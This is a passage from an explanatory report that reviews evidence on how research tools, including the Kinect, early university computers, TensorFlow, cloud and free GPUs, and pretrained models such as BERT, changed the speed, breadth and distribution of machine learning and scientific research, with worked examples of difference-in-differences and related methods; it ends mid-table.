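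A framework now lets the researcher test 80 more ideas. If they are as good as the first 20, real and false gains both grow fivefold and the share of false claims stays at 15%. If they are weaker, with only four real improvements among the 80, the researcher's claims from all 100 ideas include four real gains and 2.1 false ones. Real gains double, but claims grow 2.6-fold and about a third of them are false. The second case seems more likely, since people usually test their best ideas first.

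The re-tests can't show that tools that made experiments easier caused the problem, because nobody ran comparable re-tests on the methods of the 1990s. Weak baselines are also older than modern frameworks. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis of text search that concluded that years of reported improvements "don't add up", and they saw the same habits in recommender research before the field adopted neural networks.

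### Why a low success rate can still mean progress

A few of the re-tested ideas brought large gains. In Narang's experiment, a modified activation function called SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 without extra computation. RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling values inside the network, also improved the loss and ran faster. Both are now part of the standard design that the Llama and Mistral models share and that Zhao's team used as its baseline. In Melis's experiment, using the same table of word representations for input and output lowered perplexity by about 6 points, a larger effect than the choice of layer. These results fit with experiments that trace most efficiency gains to a few innovations.

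Muon has also held up fairly well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers used it to train the language models GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) measured a speedup of about 10% for ordinary Muon and 20 to 30% for a refined version, at the model size where the first re-test had found a speedup of only 1.1 times.

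Re-tests also undercount successes, because the most successful ideas become part of the baseline. Narang's team put layer normalization, a step that rescales values, before each block instead of after it, because every current implementation already did so. They therefore didn't count that change as a success, nor did they count the Transformer itself, which was their starting point.

Tools that made experiments easier also made the re-tests possible. Musgrave's team ran 14 methods in PyTorch and released the code. Ferrari Dacrema's team could check only methods whose inventors had shared working code. Melis's team relied on automatic tuning and thousands of training runs, which would have been impractical on 2005 hardware.

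Trying more ideas can speed up progress even if most of them fail. In the example above, the researcher with the framework still finds twice as many real improvements. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested something similar with AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check each new version on the same benchmark. Keeping the best-scoring version led to some false improvements, but the final agents were still 7.04 points better on fresh data. A more careful rule gained 7.02 points, and a strict Bonferroni-style rule gained only 2.35 because it rejected too many real improvements.

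This works when a mistake does little harm, as when an agent adopts a useless change. A false gain in a published paper does more harm, because other people build on it. In recommender research, later papers used a method called neural collaborative filtering as a strong baseline even though simple methods beat it on one of its two original data sets. The main recommender conference has had a track for reproducibility papers since 2020, but *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that this work has improved documentation more than it has broadened methods. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) still found badly tuned baselines in a newer branch of the field, and none of the papers it examined came with the code for its baselines.

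## Natural experiments: what happened to research when a new tool arrived

Re-testing a published gain can show whether it is real, but not what the same researchers would have achieved without their tools. When a tool arrives suddenly and reaches only some people, comparing them with those who didn't get it gives a partial answer. Economists have studied three such arrivals in detail: a video game sensor that made motion tracking cheap in 2010, the first computers at American universities, and Google's free release of TensorFlow in 2015.

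### How difference-in-differences works

All three studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a new tool reaches one group of researchers and not another, and we count the papers each person publishes per year. The numbers here are invented:

| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who got the tool | 3.0 | 3.9 | +0.9 |
| Comparison group | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
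| Difference | 1.0 | 1.6 | **+0.6** |

After the tool arrived, its users published 1.6 more papers a year than the comparison group, but 1.0 of that gap existed beforehand. The users' own output rose by 0.9 papers a year, which includes the effect of anything that helped everybody, such as a growing number of conferences. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the users' change removes both the earlier gap and the shared gains, leaving 0.6 papers a year.

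This subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, the users' output would have risen by the same 0.3 as the comparison group's. Nobody can observe whether this is true. If the users were ambitious and their output would have risen by 0.6 anyway, the tool added only 0.3, and if it would have risen by 0.9, the tool added nothing. Researchers usually check whether the gap between the groups was steady over several earlier years. An event study does this formally by estimating the gap separately for each year before and after the tool arrived. A steady gap makes the assumption more believable, but something else could still have affected one group in the same year as the tool.

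The estimate also depends on whether we assume that, without the tool, both groups would have grown by the same number of papers or by the same percentage. The comparison group grew by 15%. If the users would also have grown by 15%, they would have reached 3.45 papers without the tool, so the tool added 0.45 papers instead of 0.6. The choice of assumption matters less when the two groups start at similar levels, so researchers often pick comparison groups with similar past output.

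Finally, the tool must not affect the comparison group. If users share the tool with their colleagues, the comparison group improves too, and the estimate of the tool's effect is too small. The estimate is too large if users take conference places that others would have had.

### The Kinect and motion sensing

The Kinect was an add-on for Microsoft's Xbox 360 game console that let people play by moving their bodies. It went on sale on November 4, 2010, and used a depth sensor and software to track movement in three dimensions. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) used the launch to study what happens when a device automates a core research task.

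Before the Kinect, researchers who wanted a computer to follow movement had two main options. They could write software that inferred depth from ordinary camera images, or they could buy a depth camera for $10,000 to $20,000 and write code to clean up its low-resolution output. The Kinect cost $150, and a novice could use its data without specialist programming.

Microsoft had not designed the Kinect for research, and at first said it would work with law enforcement to stop people from tampering with the device. A company that sold electronics kits offered a prize for software connecting the Kinect to an ordinary computer, and a Spanish student, Héctor Martín, won it a week after the launch. No laboratory could have planned its projects around this unexpected use of the device, which strengthens the study.

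Furman and Teodoridis took their data from IEEE Xplore, a large database of engineering and computer science publications. They compared 2007–2010 with 2011–2014 for researchers who published in both periods. "Within-area" researchers, or insiders, had published on motion sensing before the launch, while "outside-area" researchers, or outsiders, did so only afterward. Furman and Teodoridis matched each group to other researchers who had similar output, numbers of coauthors and ranges of topics before 2011.

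| | Papers per year, 2007–2010 | Papers per year, 2011–2014 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 1.18 | 1.25 | +9% |
| Their comparison group | 1.21 | 1.15 | |
| Outsiders | 1.07 | 1.68 | +65% |
| Their comparison group | 1.09 | 1.02 | |

The estimates also adjust for career length and for differences between individuals, so they differ slightly from the averages alone. Weighting each paper by its citations gives a gain of 9% for insiders and about 70% for outsiders, so the extra papers don't seem to have been weaker. About half of the insiders' gain comes from the decline in their comparison group. If insiders would not have declined without the Kinect, its effect on them was closer to 6%.

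The Kinect also changed what researchers worked on. Furman and Teodoridis used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, to sort each year's abstracts into about 50 topics. Insiders covered 8% more topics a year than their comparison group, and outsiders covered 65% more. The insiders most specialized in motion sensing broadened their work more than other insiders. One researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that the field had moved from studying how to get shape and motion to studying how to use them, for example in robots.

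More new authors also entered motion-sensing research. In 2010, about 1.0% of authors appearing in the database for the first time had a motion-sensing paper that year. By 2014 the share was 2.5%, or 2,985 people, even though the number of other new authors had fallen. Outsiders worked with 59% more new coauthors a year than their comparison group. Teodoridis had found in a 2018 study, which the later one builds on, that wider access to a research technology brought specialists from other areas into research teams.

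### Why the outsiders' gain is probably too large

Researchers counted as insiders based on what they had published before the launch, and as outsiders if they published on motion sensing after it. The outsiders' later output therefore helped determine who was in their group. People who publish a lot have more chances to write a paper on any given subject.

Suppose, for example, that two equally large groups of researchers published at the same rate before 2011. Afterward, for reasons unrelated to the Kinect, researchers in the first group publish 4 papers each and those in the second publish 12. If every paper has a 5% chance of involving motion sensing, 19% of the first group and 46% of the second will write at least one motion-sensing paper and count as outsiders. The outsiders will average 9.7 papers and everyone else 7.2, a gap of 35%, although the tool had no effect on anyone's output.

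Furman and Teodoridis also estimated the effect without the outsiders' motion-sensing papers, and the gain fell from 65% to 36%. They read the remaining gain as evidence that the Kinect helped outsiders with all their work. That may be partly true, but leaving out those papers doesn't remove the selection, and in the example it still leaves a gap of 18%. The 9% estimate for insiders is much more trustworthy.

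For both groups, the study cannot fully separate the labor the Kinect saved from the money it saved. Furman and Teodoridis argue that labor mattered more, since well-funded universities and companies were among the institutions whose number of highly cited motion-sensing papers grew most. They also acknowledge that the Kinect was famous, so some of the extra papers in both groups may have appeared because editors and researchers found the device exciting.

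### The first computers at American universities

The first digital computers were a much larger technical jump. ENIAC, completed in 1946, was about 1,000 times faster than earlier calculating machines. Universities acquired computers at different times, mainly because of the cost. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 money. New York University got one in November 1952, and the manufacturer gave one to the University of Chicago in May 1958.

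*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, an April 2026 draft by Aldighieri and Malpassi, uses these differences in timing. It links records of published papers to a list of 2,200 computer installations at 184 research universities, compiled from 82 surveys and from university archives. Remote access was poor until the late 1960s, so researchers could rarely use a computer at another university. The National Science Foundation also made campus-wide access a condition of its grants. The date of a university's first installation is therefore a fairly good measure of when its researchers gained access.

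The draft's evidence from comparing papers that do and don't mention computers is easy to confuse with its evidence from comparing universities before and after their first computer arrived.

The best-known numbers come from the comparison of papers. Papers that mention computers received about 20% more citations than other papers, after adjusting for author, year, university and topic. They were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to be in the top 1% of their subfield and year, an increase of nearly 50% relative to the average chance of 1.9%.

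These numbers describe an association. Computer time was scarce, and researchers probably spent it on their most promising projects, which might have been cited more anyway. Computer users also received 4.3 times as many citations over their careers as other authors with similar numbers of papers, and they were already ahead when their university got its first computer. Adjusting for the author removes lasting differences between people but does not account for which projects they chose to use computers for.

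In slides of the same title from May 2026, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) correctly list the 20% and 50% separately from the effects of installing a computer. A backup table in the slides also weakens the 50% figure. When they adjusted for each paper's topic, using its title, abstract and place in the citation network, the advantage in citations stayed near 20%. The advantage in reaching the top 1% fell from 0.9 to 0.5 percentage points, a relative advantage closer to 25% than to 50%.

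### What changed after a computer arrived

In the event study, papers mentioning computers appeared right after a university installed its first computer. Ten years later, the university was publishing about 25 more of these papers a year, equal to roughly 10% of its average output.

To estimate the effect on research as a whole, Aldighieri and Malpassi added a third comparison, between subfields. They sorted subfields by how many papers in each mentioned manual or mechanical calculation in 1940–1944. Digital computers did not yet exist, so this measures how much a subfield needed them, not how much it later used them.

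Suppose that after its computer arrives, a university publishes 40% more in calculation-heavy subfields and 25% more in the rest. At universities still waiting for a computer, both kinds of subfield grow by 20%. The gap between them widens by 15 points at the first university and doesn't change at the others, so the estimated effect of the computer is 15 points. This method is called a triple difference. A large grant that raises output equally in both kinds of subfield doesn't affect the estimate.

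| Change in calculation-heavy subfields relative to others, after ten years | Physical sciences | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | +15% | +10% |
| Citations per paper | +22% | +32% |

Aldighieri and Malpassi found no clear effect in the life and health sciences, where early reliance on calculation poorly predicted later computer use.

The triple difference leaves out any gain that all subfields shared. In separate estimates for each subfield, publications rose by about 31% in subfields with a high need for calculation and about 17% in those with a low need, while citations per paper rose by 51% and 24%, respectively. These totals are larger, but a campus-wide grant could also have produced part of them.

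After computers arrived, theory, simulation and work on methods took up a larger share of papers, and empirical studies a smaller share, although their number still grew. Computers also revived old ideas. Papers that mention computers tended to cite some unusually old work that other researchers had long neglected. For example, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by calculation in 1922, but nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough until a team ran a forecast on ENIAC in 1950.

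### How far to trust the mainframe estimates

The citation gains look too large for computers to have caused them directly. If about 10% of a university's papers used computers and each received 20% more citations, average citations would rise by only 2%. The share was higher in calculation-heavy subfields, but even if every paper there used one, the rise would be 20%, below both estimates of 22% and 32%. The keyword search may have missed some computer use, and computers may have improved papers that never mention them. Universities may also have attracted better researchers.

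Hiring is a serious possible explanation, because the number of authors also grew faster in calculation-heavy subfields. If a physicist moved to a university for its computer, that university gained papers that another one lost. Even where the new authors had not come from other universities, part of the growth in publications came from having more people, not from each person doing more.

The ten-year estimates also rest on a narrow comparison. All 184 universities had a computer by 1969, and a university can only be compared with others that didn't have one yet. The ten-year effect therefore comes from comparing universities that got a computer by about 1958 with those that got one more than a decade after the earliest. Late adopters may have been on a different path for other reasons. Aldighieri and Malpassi point out that many universities paid for computers with gifts or special equipment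 grants, which weakens the link between getting a computer and general growth in funding but doesn't remove it.

A standard regression estimated that getting a computer reduced the number of papers mentioning computers by about two a year, while methods designed for tools that arrive at different times estimated an increase of more than five. The standard regression gets the sign wrong because it also uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. If an early adopter goes from 10 to 20 computer papers while a new adopter goes from 0 to 2, this comparison puts the effect of the new computer at 2 − 10 = −8 papers.

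The breadth result is the weakest. In the estimates for single subfields, Aldighieri and Malpassi counted a university with no papers in a subfield as having zero topics per paper. A university that published its first paper there would therefore seem to broaden its research, even if the paper covered one narrow subject.

### The release of TensorFlow

TensorFlow is the only one of the three tools made for machine learning. *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) treated its open-source release on November 9, 2015, as a natural experiment, but studied companies' stock market value rather than their research.

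He reasoned that a company may already have paid for data, computers and projects that need people who can train neural networks. If a free tool makes that skill easier to learn, more people will have it and hiring them will cost less. The company's earlier investments are then worth more, so investors should raise its share price before it hires anyone. A company without such projects should gain little.

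Rock counted the AI skills that employees of publicly traded companies listed on LinkedIn in each quarter from 2014 to 2017, and used the counts as a sign of how much each company had already invested. He compared companies with more and fewer AI skills before and after the release, leaving out Google. Afterward, each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with $7.2 million to $11.2 million more market value. The gap between the companies showed no clear trend before the release and widened from about the end of 2015. The market value associated with other skills, such as management and advertising, did not jump in the same way.

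The gains came mostly from a few companies. Excluding the fifth of companies with the most AI skills lowered the estimate to about $3 million per 1% and left it only weakly significant. Rock also compared each group with a weighted mix of companies that had followed a similar path before the release. By that method, the 60 companies whose staff listed deep learning skills gained an average of $14.3 billion.

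This comes to about $860 billion for 60 companies, which is hard to attribute to one software library, especially since Theano, Caffe and Torch were already free. It seems more likely that investors were responding to deep learning as a whole, and that companies with such staff were growing for many reasons. Rock acknowledges that he can't be certain TensorFlow was the cause and says that another event may have made AI skills more plentiful at the same time. Searches for deep learning, activity on GitHub and new LinkedIn skills all picked up around then.

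The estimates have also changed between versions. In slides from an earlier version, Rock (2021) estimated the effect of doubling AI skills at $3.3 billion, compared with $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion in the 2022 paper. In the slides, companies in the middle of the range gained most, while in the 2022 paper, companies with the most AI skills did.

Even if the market value estimates are right, they measure what investors expected. Rock found no evidence that companies with more AI skills earned more revenue from the same capital and staff during these years. The benefits may have been still to come, or investors may have been too optimistic. His results also don't cover how many experiments anyone ran or how good the resulting models were.

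### Comparing the three

| Event | Comparison | Outcome | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinect, 2010 | Motion-sensing researchers and similar people in other areas | Papers per person | +9% for insiders |
| First university computer, 1951–1969 | Universities with and without a computer, and subfields that needed one more or less | Papers per subfield | +10% to +15% relative to other subfields |
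| TensorFlow, 2015 | Companies with more and fewer AI skills | Market value | $7.2–11.2 million per 1% more AI skills |

The two studies of research output suggest that very large task speedups can lead to modest increases in the number of papers. Computers made calculation about a thousand times faster, but in the years after a university installed its first one, publications in the subfields that most needed calculation were about 31% higher on average. The Kinect took over much of the programming in motion sensing, and researchers already in that field published 9% more. Amdahl's law would give that result if the work the Kinect replaced had taken up about 8% of their time. They may also have used the saved time on more difficult projects, in which case counting papers understates the benefit.

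The tools seem to have changed what people researched more clearly than how much research they did. Motion-sensing researchers moved from collecting data to using it, and scientists with computers moved toward simulation and numerical methods. Some of this work, such as forecasting the weather by calculation, had been impossible before, but some may have replaced equally good work that the new tool didn't help with. Neither study can show how much was lost.

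The Kinect helped people without specialist training enter a field, while mainframes mostly helped researchers whose university could obtain one. Frameworks resemble the Kinect because they let people train networks without deriving gradients. But researchers still needed a GPU, so frameworks alone may not have opened the field as widely. Economists have also used the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 to study who takes part in AI research, and the arrival of cloud services to study start-ups.

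None of the three studies measures algorithmic progress in machine learning. Paper and citation counts are poor measures of it, because a paper that halves the cost of training counts the same as one whose gain disappears when someone re-tests it, and researchers sometimes cite weak methods heavily as baselines.

Difference-in-differences may be unable to measure how much a tool sped up algorithmic progress. Anyone could download TensorFlow on the day of its release, so there was no comparison group without access. Rationing a tool would create such a group, but if the researchers with the tool published a better way to train networks, the others would adopt that training method too. Both groups would then train equally good models with the same computation, and the estimated effect would be zero even if the tool had sped up the whole field.

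## Observational studies: cloud computing, free GPUs and academic research

Frameworks were free, but researchers still needed a GPU. Cloud computing had begun to lower that barrier in 2006, when Amazon started renting out storage and computers, and free notebooks lowered it further a decade later. Most of the evidence on how this affected research is observational: it compares people who had different amounts of computing power (compute) for reasons no experimenter controlled.

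### What renting changed

Before 2006, a company starting an online service had to buy enough machines in advance to meet demand in the unlikely event that the service took off. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, point out that renting hardware costs more per unit than owning it, but lets a customer start small. The file storage company Dropbox kept its files on Amazon's machines from its founding in 2007 until 2015, when it had grown large enough to save money by moving to its own.

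Renting also lets researchers do many runs at once. Testing 20 settings at ten hours per run takes one rented GPU more than eight days. Twenty rented GPUs finish in ten hours and cost the same, because both use 200 GPU-hours. This saves time only if the researcher can choose the settings in advance, since someone who picks each one after seeing the last result still waits ten hours every time.

Renters also pay for every run. Google sells Colab time in compute units, which cost ten cents each in March 2026, according to *Colab GPUs Features & Pricing* (2024, since updated). If a GPU uses five units an hour, the 200 GPU-hours cost $100. If the same GPU costs $2,000 to buy, renting is cheaper up to 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months of continuous use. Owners pay almost nothing for one more run, so they may try ideas that renters would skip.

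### What free notebooks and grants offer

Colab's free notebooks run for at most 12 hours, and Google describes free access to GPUs as "heavily restricted". It doesn't publish the usage limits, which change over time. Students and faculty at US universities can get a year of the paid version free while supplies last. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, offers two T4 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each, in sessions of up to 12 hours, according to AIMultiple. The quota is 30 hours a week, according to an older Kaggle post on NVIDIA's developer site.

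Researchers have to apply for larger amounts of free computing. Google's *TPU Research Cloud* gives those it accepts free, temporary access to a cluster of more than 1,000 of its machine learning chips. In return, they share their results and give Google feedback. They still pay for storage and for the ordinary computers that control the chips, according to Google's *FAQ*.

The US government runs a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time donated by companies and federal laboratories. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a center to turn the pilot into a permanent service. According to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot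 for AI Research*, start-up projects last up to three months, need a one-page description and take about two weeks to review, while research projects typically last a year and need a proposal of five to ten pages.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated early on that the pilot's hardware equaled about 5,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and that the time available on it came to about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is roughly ten times what it took to train GPT-3. Split evenly among 800 projects, it would give each just over 1% of the computation used to train GPT-3, although the pilot has since added hardware. The British equivalent makes larger individual grants. UKRI, the UK's research funding agency, recently offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours per project to use within six months, enough to run 11 to 34 GPUs continuously.

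### Who gained after 2012

If cheap access to computing had made AI research more equal, less wealthy universities should have gained ground. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tested this with 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treated AlexNet's 2012 win as an outside event, because few people had expected GPU-trained networks to do so well. They then compared the ten AI conferences it affected with 47 conferences in other areas of computer science.

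The two sets of conferences had not clearly followed parallel trends before 2012, so Ahmed and Wahed used generalized synthetic control instead of difference-in-differences. This method builds a stand-in for each AI conference from the non-AI conferences, much like the weighted mix of companies in Rock's TensorFlow study. For example, if company papers at one AI conference had moved before 2012 like a blend of 60% of a database conference and 40% of a networking conference, the same blend after 2012 gives an estimate of what would have happened without deep learning.

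| Group with at least one author on the paper | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the stand-in |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

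Companies published more papers mainly by working with universities. Joint papers rose by about 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone rose by about 8. Most of the new partners were at top-50 universities.

Two checks support the method. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they treated software engineering conferences as the affected ones, or when they dated the breakthrough to 2009. Lower-ranked universities lost share, but they may still have published more papers than before. The model predicts more papers from every group as a conference grows, and AI conferences grew very fast, so these universities could have published more and still fallen short of the predicted number.

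The result also doesn't show that compute was the cause, since companies had private data and high salaries too. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists. Among those with PhDs, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from around 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020, while the share at six large technology companies rose from 5% to 11%. Those who moved to these companies published about 57% fewer papers after five years than people who took tenure-track jobs. Some of the universities' lost share could therefore come from losing researchers, and paper counts miss research that companies kept private.

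*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and classed a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter at the time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with over a billion parameters, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

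They also examined about 1.2 million publications on 25 machine learning topics from 2012 to 2021. When words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in a topic's abstracts, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modeling. This fits with academics leaving topics when the computing gets expensive, but the causation could partly run in the other direction. Such words spread almost twice as fast in industry abstracts as in academic ones, so they will become more common in any topic that companies enter for commercial reasons. Many academics moved to studying models that companies had already trained, which takes far less compute.

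### Do researchers with more compute produce more?

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) published at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. Institutions with more total computing speed published more of these papers and received more citations per paper. GPU count alone was a weaker predictor, probably because it treats old and new chips the same. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46.

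Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 papers that reported both the type and number of GPUs, they measured computing capability as the number of GPUs multiplied by the chip's peak speed. From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most capability had 84 to 90% of the total each year but only 27 to 32% of the citations. On average, a paper in that group had roughly 27 times the capability of the other papers and received about 1.7 times as many citations.

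After adjusting for year, conference and topic, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times more hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations within their topic. Hardware explained less than half a percent of the remaining differences in citation rank.

Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the cyberinfrastructure production function model to R1 institutions*, studied whole universities instead of single papers. They used a production function, an equation that economists use to predict output from labor and equipment. The output was a university's yearly publications in all fields, and the inputs were the speed of its central computers and the salaries of the staff who ran them. Across five US research universities, an extra 100 teraflops (100 trillion operations per second) was associated with about 20 more publications a year, and an extra $100,000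 in salaries with 137 more.

The salary estimate comes to about $730 per publication, which is too low to be the real cost of producing one. A growing university hires more professors, wins more grants and expands its computing center, but the equation attributes all the extra papers to the computing center. Smith and colleagues also ran the relationship in reverse to estimate how much computing a university with a given output should have. This is reasonable for planning a budget, but it shows that the same data could equally mean that successful universities buy more computers.

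### Why the estimates can be too high or too low

The estimates for individual papers have the same problem. Some researchers have plenty of compute because they had already done good work. Well-known groups get more GPUs and more citations, and a widely noticed paper helps its authors win their next hardware grant. Companies also recruit people who are already productive. Miserocchi and colleagues compared first-time authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected, and found that acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

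Other errors, such as poor reporting, make compute look less useful than it is. Hao and colleagues asked authors how many GPUs they had used and could compare the answer with the published number for 140 papers. Authors had used more than they reported in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some had not counted experiments that didn't make it into the paper. Chen and colleagues knew the largest setup each paper described but not how long it ran, so a group that used eight GPUs for a day looks the same as one that used them for a year. Random errors like these blur the difference between heavy and light users, which shrinks the estimated effect.

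Studying only accepted papers also shrinks the estimated effect of compute. Suppose a good idea adds ten citations, plentiful compute adds another ten, and half of all papers have each, independently of the other. Among all papers, those with plentiful compute average 15 citations and the rest average 5, so the gap equals the true effect of ten. If conferences reject papers that have neither, the accepted papers with little compute all have good ideas and average 10 citations, while those with plentiful compute still average 15. The gap falls to five, half of the true effect.

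Adjusting for topic has a similar result if compute determines which topics people can work on. A student who gives up on language modeling for lack of GPUs and writes a well-cited paper on grammar instead counts as evidence that GPUs don't matter. As with the natural experiments, we can't tell from these estimates whether the field moved faster, because citations mostly measure how researchers rank against each other.

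### What cheap experiments did to start-ups

The best evidence that cheaper experiments change what people try comes from start-up investing rather than research. Investors in start-ups usually pay for a small first test of a business, then decide whether to put in more. Ewens and colleagues studied these investors using the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud, an outside event that made the first test much cheaper for some businesses but not for others.

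In one of their examples, a start-up that passes its first test has a 40% chance of becoming worth $100 million, but needs another $10 million to get there. Passing the test is therefore worth $30 million (0.4 × 100 − 10). If the test costs $4 million, an investor should pay for it only when the chance of passing is at least 4/30, or about 13%. If the cost falls to $2 million, the threshold drops to about 7%, so investors will back ideas that are more likely to fail but are worth just as much when they succeed.

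Ewens and colleagues studied 8,961 start-ups that received their first funding between 2002 and 2010, comparing industries that could use the cloud, such as software and online retail, with industries that couldn't, such as drugs and semiconductors. After 2006, first investments in the cloud industries were 15 to 27% smaller relative to the others. The number of newly funded companies rose from about 375 to over 700 a year in the cloud industries and from about 350 to 450 in the others. The new companies in the cloud industries had younger, less experienced founders and failed more often. But those that got a second round of funding had gained 15 to 20% more in value since the first than companies in the other industries.

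By the third year, surviving companies in both groups had raised the same total amount, so the cloud made it cheaper to start a company but not to grow it large. This pattern also makes the study more convincing, because a general boom in online business would not obviously explain smaller first investments followed by normal later ones. Ewens and colleagues got the same results after excluding companies connected with smartphone apps, another possible cause. Two of the three researchers advise and invest in a venture fund that supplied some of the data.

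Researchers who can rent a GPU for an afternoon face a similar choice, and should also be more willing to test unlikely ideas. The study also suggests two drawbacks. Investors took fewer seats on company boards, so each start-up got less attention. Similarly, a researcher who can easily try 20 variants may run each one only once. Investment also shifted toward businesses that could be tested quickly, and away from complex technologies whose first experiments cost more and reveal less. A similar shift in machine learning would put ideas that work only at large scale at a disadvantage.

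### Faster researchers or wider access?

None of these studies timed researchers before and after they got access to the cloud or a free notebook, so there is no direct estimate of how much it sped up individuals. The size of the free offers gives some idea of who they could have helped. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median foundation model project took 123 days. Over that time, Kaggle's quota adds up to about 530 hours of sessions, or at most 1,050 GPU-hours on its two T4 chips. The median paper used four GPUs, which could run for about 11,800 GPU-hours in the same period. The free quota would cover such a project only if its GPUs were idle nine-tenths of the time, and most of the papers used faster chips than a T4.

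Free notebooks therefore probably made the most difference to people who had no GPU at all, such as students and researchers at poorer universities. They could learn, debug code and run small experiments that they otherwise wouldn't have attempted. A laboratory that already had a few GPUs would have saved little. Grants as large as the British ones could each support several typical published projects, but they reach far fewer people.

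Meanwhile, the largest models moved out of reach of academic researchers. By the end of Ahmed and Wahed's data, Colab had been open to the public for about two years and Amazon had been renting out computers for 13 years. Universities ranked below 200 had still lost ground at the main AI conferences, though they might have lost more without free access to GPUs. Ahmed and Wahed cite research on Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet, which had the opposite effect and helped researchers at mid-ranked universities more than those at elite ones. Bitnet made collaboration easier, and a university gained no advantage from having far more of it than others.

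None of these studies compared people who used free notebooks with similar people who did not. This comparison would be hard because anyone with a Google account can use Colab, and Google adjusts each user's limits without publishing them. Grant programs would be easier to study. NSF could compare applicants who narrowly won time on NAIRR with those who narrowly missed out, as Miserocchi and colleagues did with accepted and rejected conference papers. NSF and Bruch count the projects and teams the pilot has supported, but those counts don't show what the teams would have done without it.

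## Reuse data and training tests: what pretrained models saved

A free notebook has far too little computing power to train a large language model, but it can adapt one that somebody else has trained. Adapting other people's models became routine in the late 2010s, once laboratories published checkpoints and hubs distributed them. While a framework helps a researcher write a training script faster, a checkpoint lets them skip an entire training run, along with its data collection and debugging.

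### How transfer learning works

Transfer learning means training a network on one task and using its weights as the starting point for another. A network that classifies photographs learns to pick out edges and textures, and a network that locates pedestrians needs to do the same. By 2014, vision researchers were starting from networks trained on ImageNet.

BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, was not the first pretrained language model, but it is one of the best documented. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT*, the method works like this:

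1. Google's researchers took 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, hid about 15% of them at random, and trained the network to guess the hidden words. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything. The network also learned to judge whether one sentence had followed another.
2. They saved the weights, of which there are 110 million in BERT-Base and 340 million in BERT-Large.
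3. For a new task, the user adds a small output layer with one output per possible answer. A task with three answers adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to BERT-Base.
4. The user then continues training the whole network on labeled examples of the new task, in small steps. This is called fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues typically went through the examples three times.

Instead of fine-tuning BERT, a user can leave its weights unchanged, run each example through it once, store the outputs and train a small network on them. On a test of finding names in text, this scored 96.1, against 96.4 for fine-tuning BERT-Base. Because BERT processes each example only once, the method suits someone who wants to run many small experiments.

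### From a code release to two lines

At first, using BERT took some effort. According to the instructions in Google Research's *BERT* code release, users downloaded a file of weights, a vocabulary and a list of settings, then ran a command with about a dozen options. Eigenwillig and Martins (2020), in *Making BERT Easier with Preprocessing Models From TensorFlow Hub*, recalled that the code for turning text into inputs originally sat outside TensorFlow. Within days of Google's announcement, researchers at Hugging Face had a PyTorch version that could load the same weights. With their library, these two lines now download BERT-Base and add an output layer for three answers:

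```python
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification as Model
model = Model.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased", num_labels=3)
```

Putting another model's name in the quotation marks loads that model instead, so a researcher can compare five checkpoints without learning five codebases.

### What BERT cost to train and to adapt

Google Research reported that pretraining BERT took four days on 4 to 16 Cloud TPUs, machines that each contain four of Google's machine learning chips. Tim Dettmers (2018), who writes about deep learning hardware, gave the numbers as 4 for BERT-Base and 16 for BERT-Large. Google Research also reported that anyone starting from the pretrained checkpoints could replicate the paper's results in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU.

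| | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
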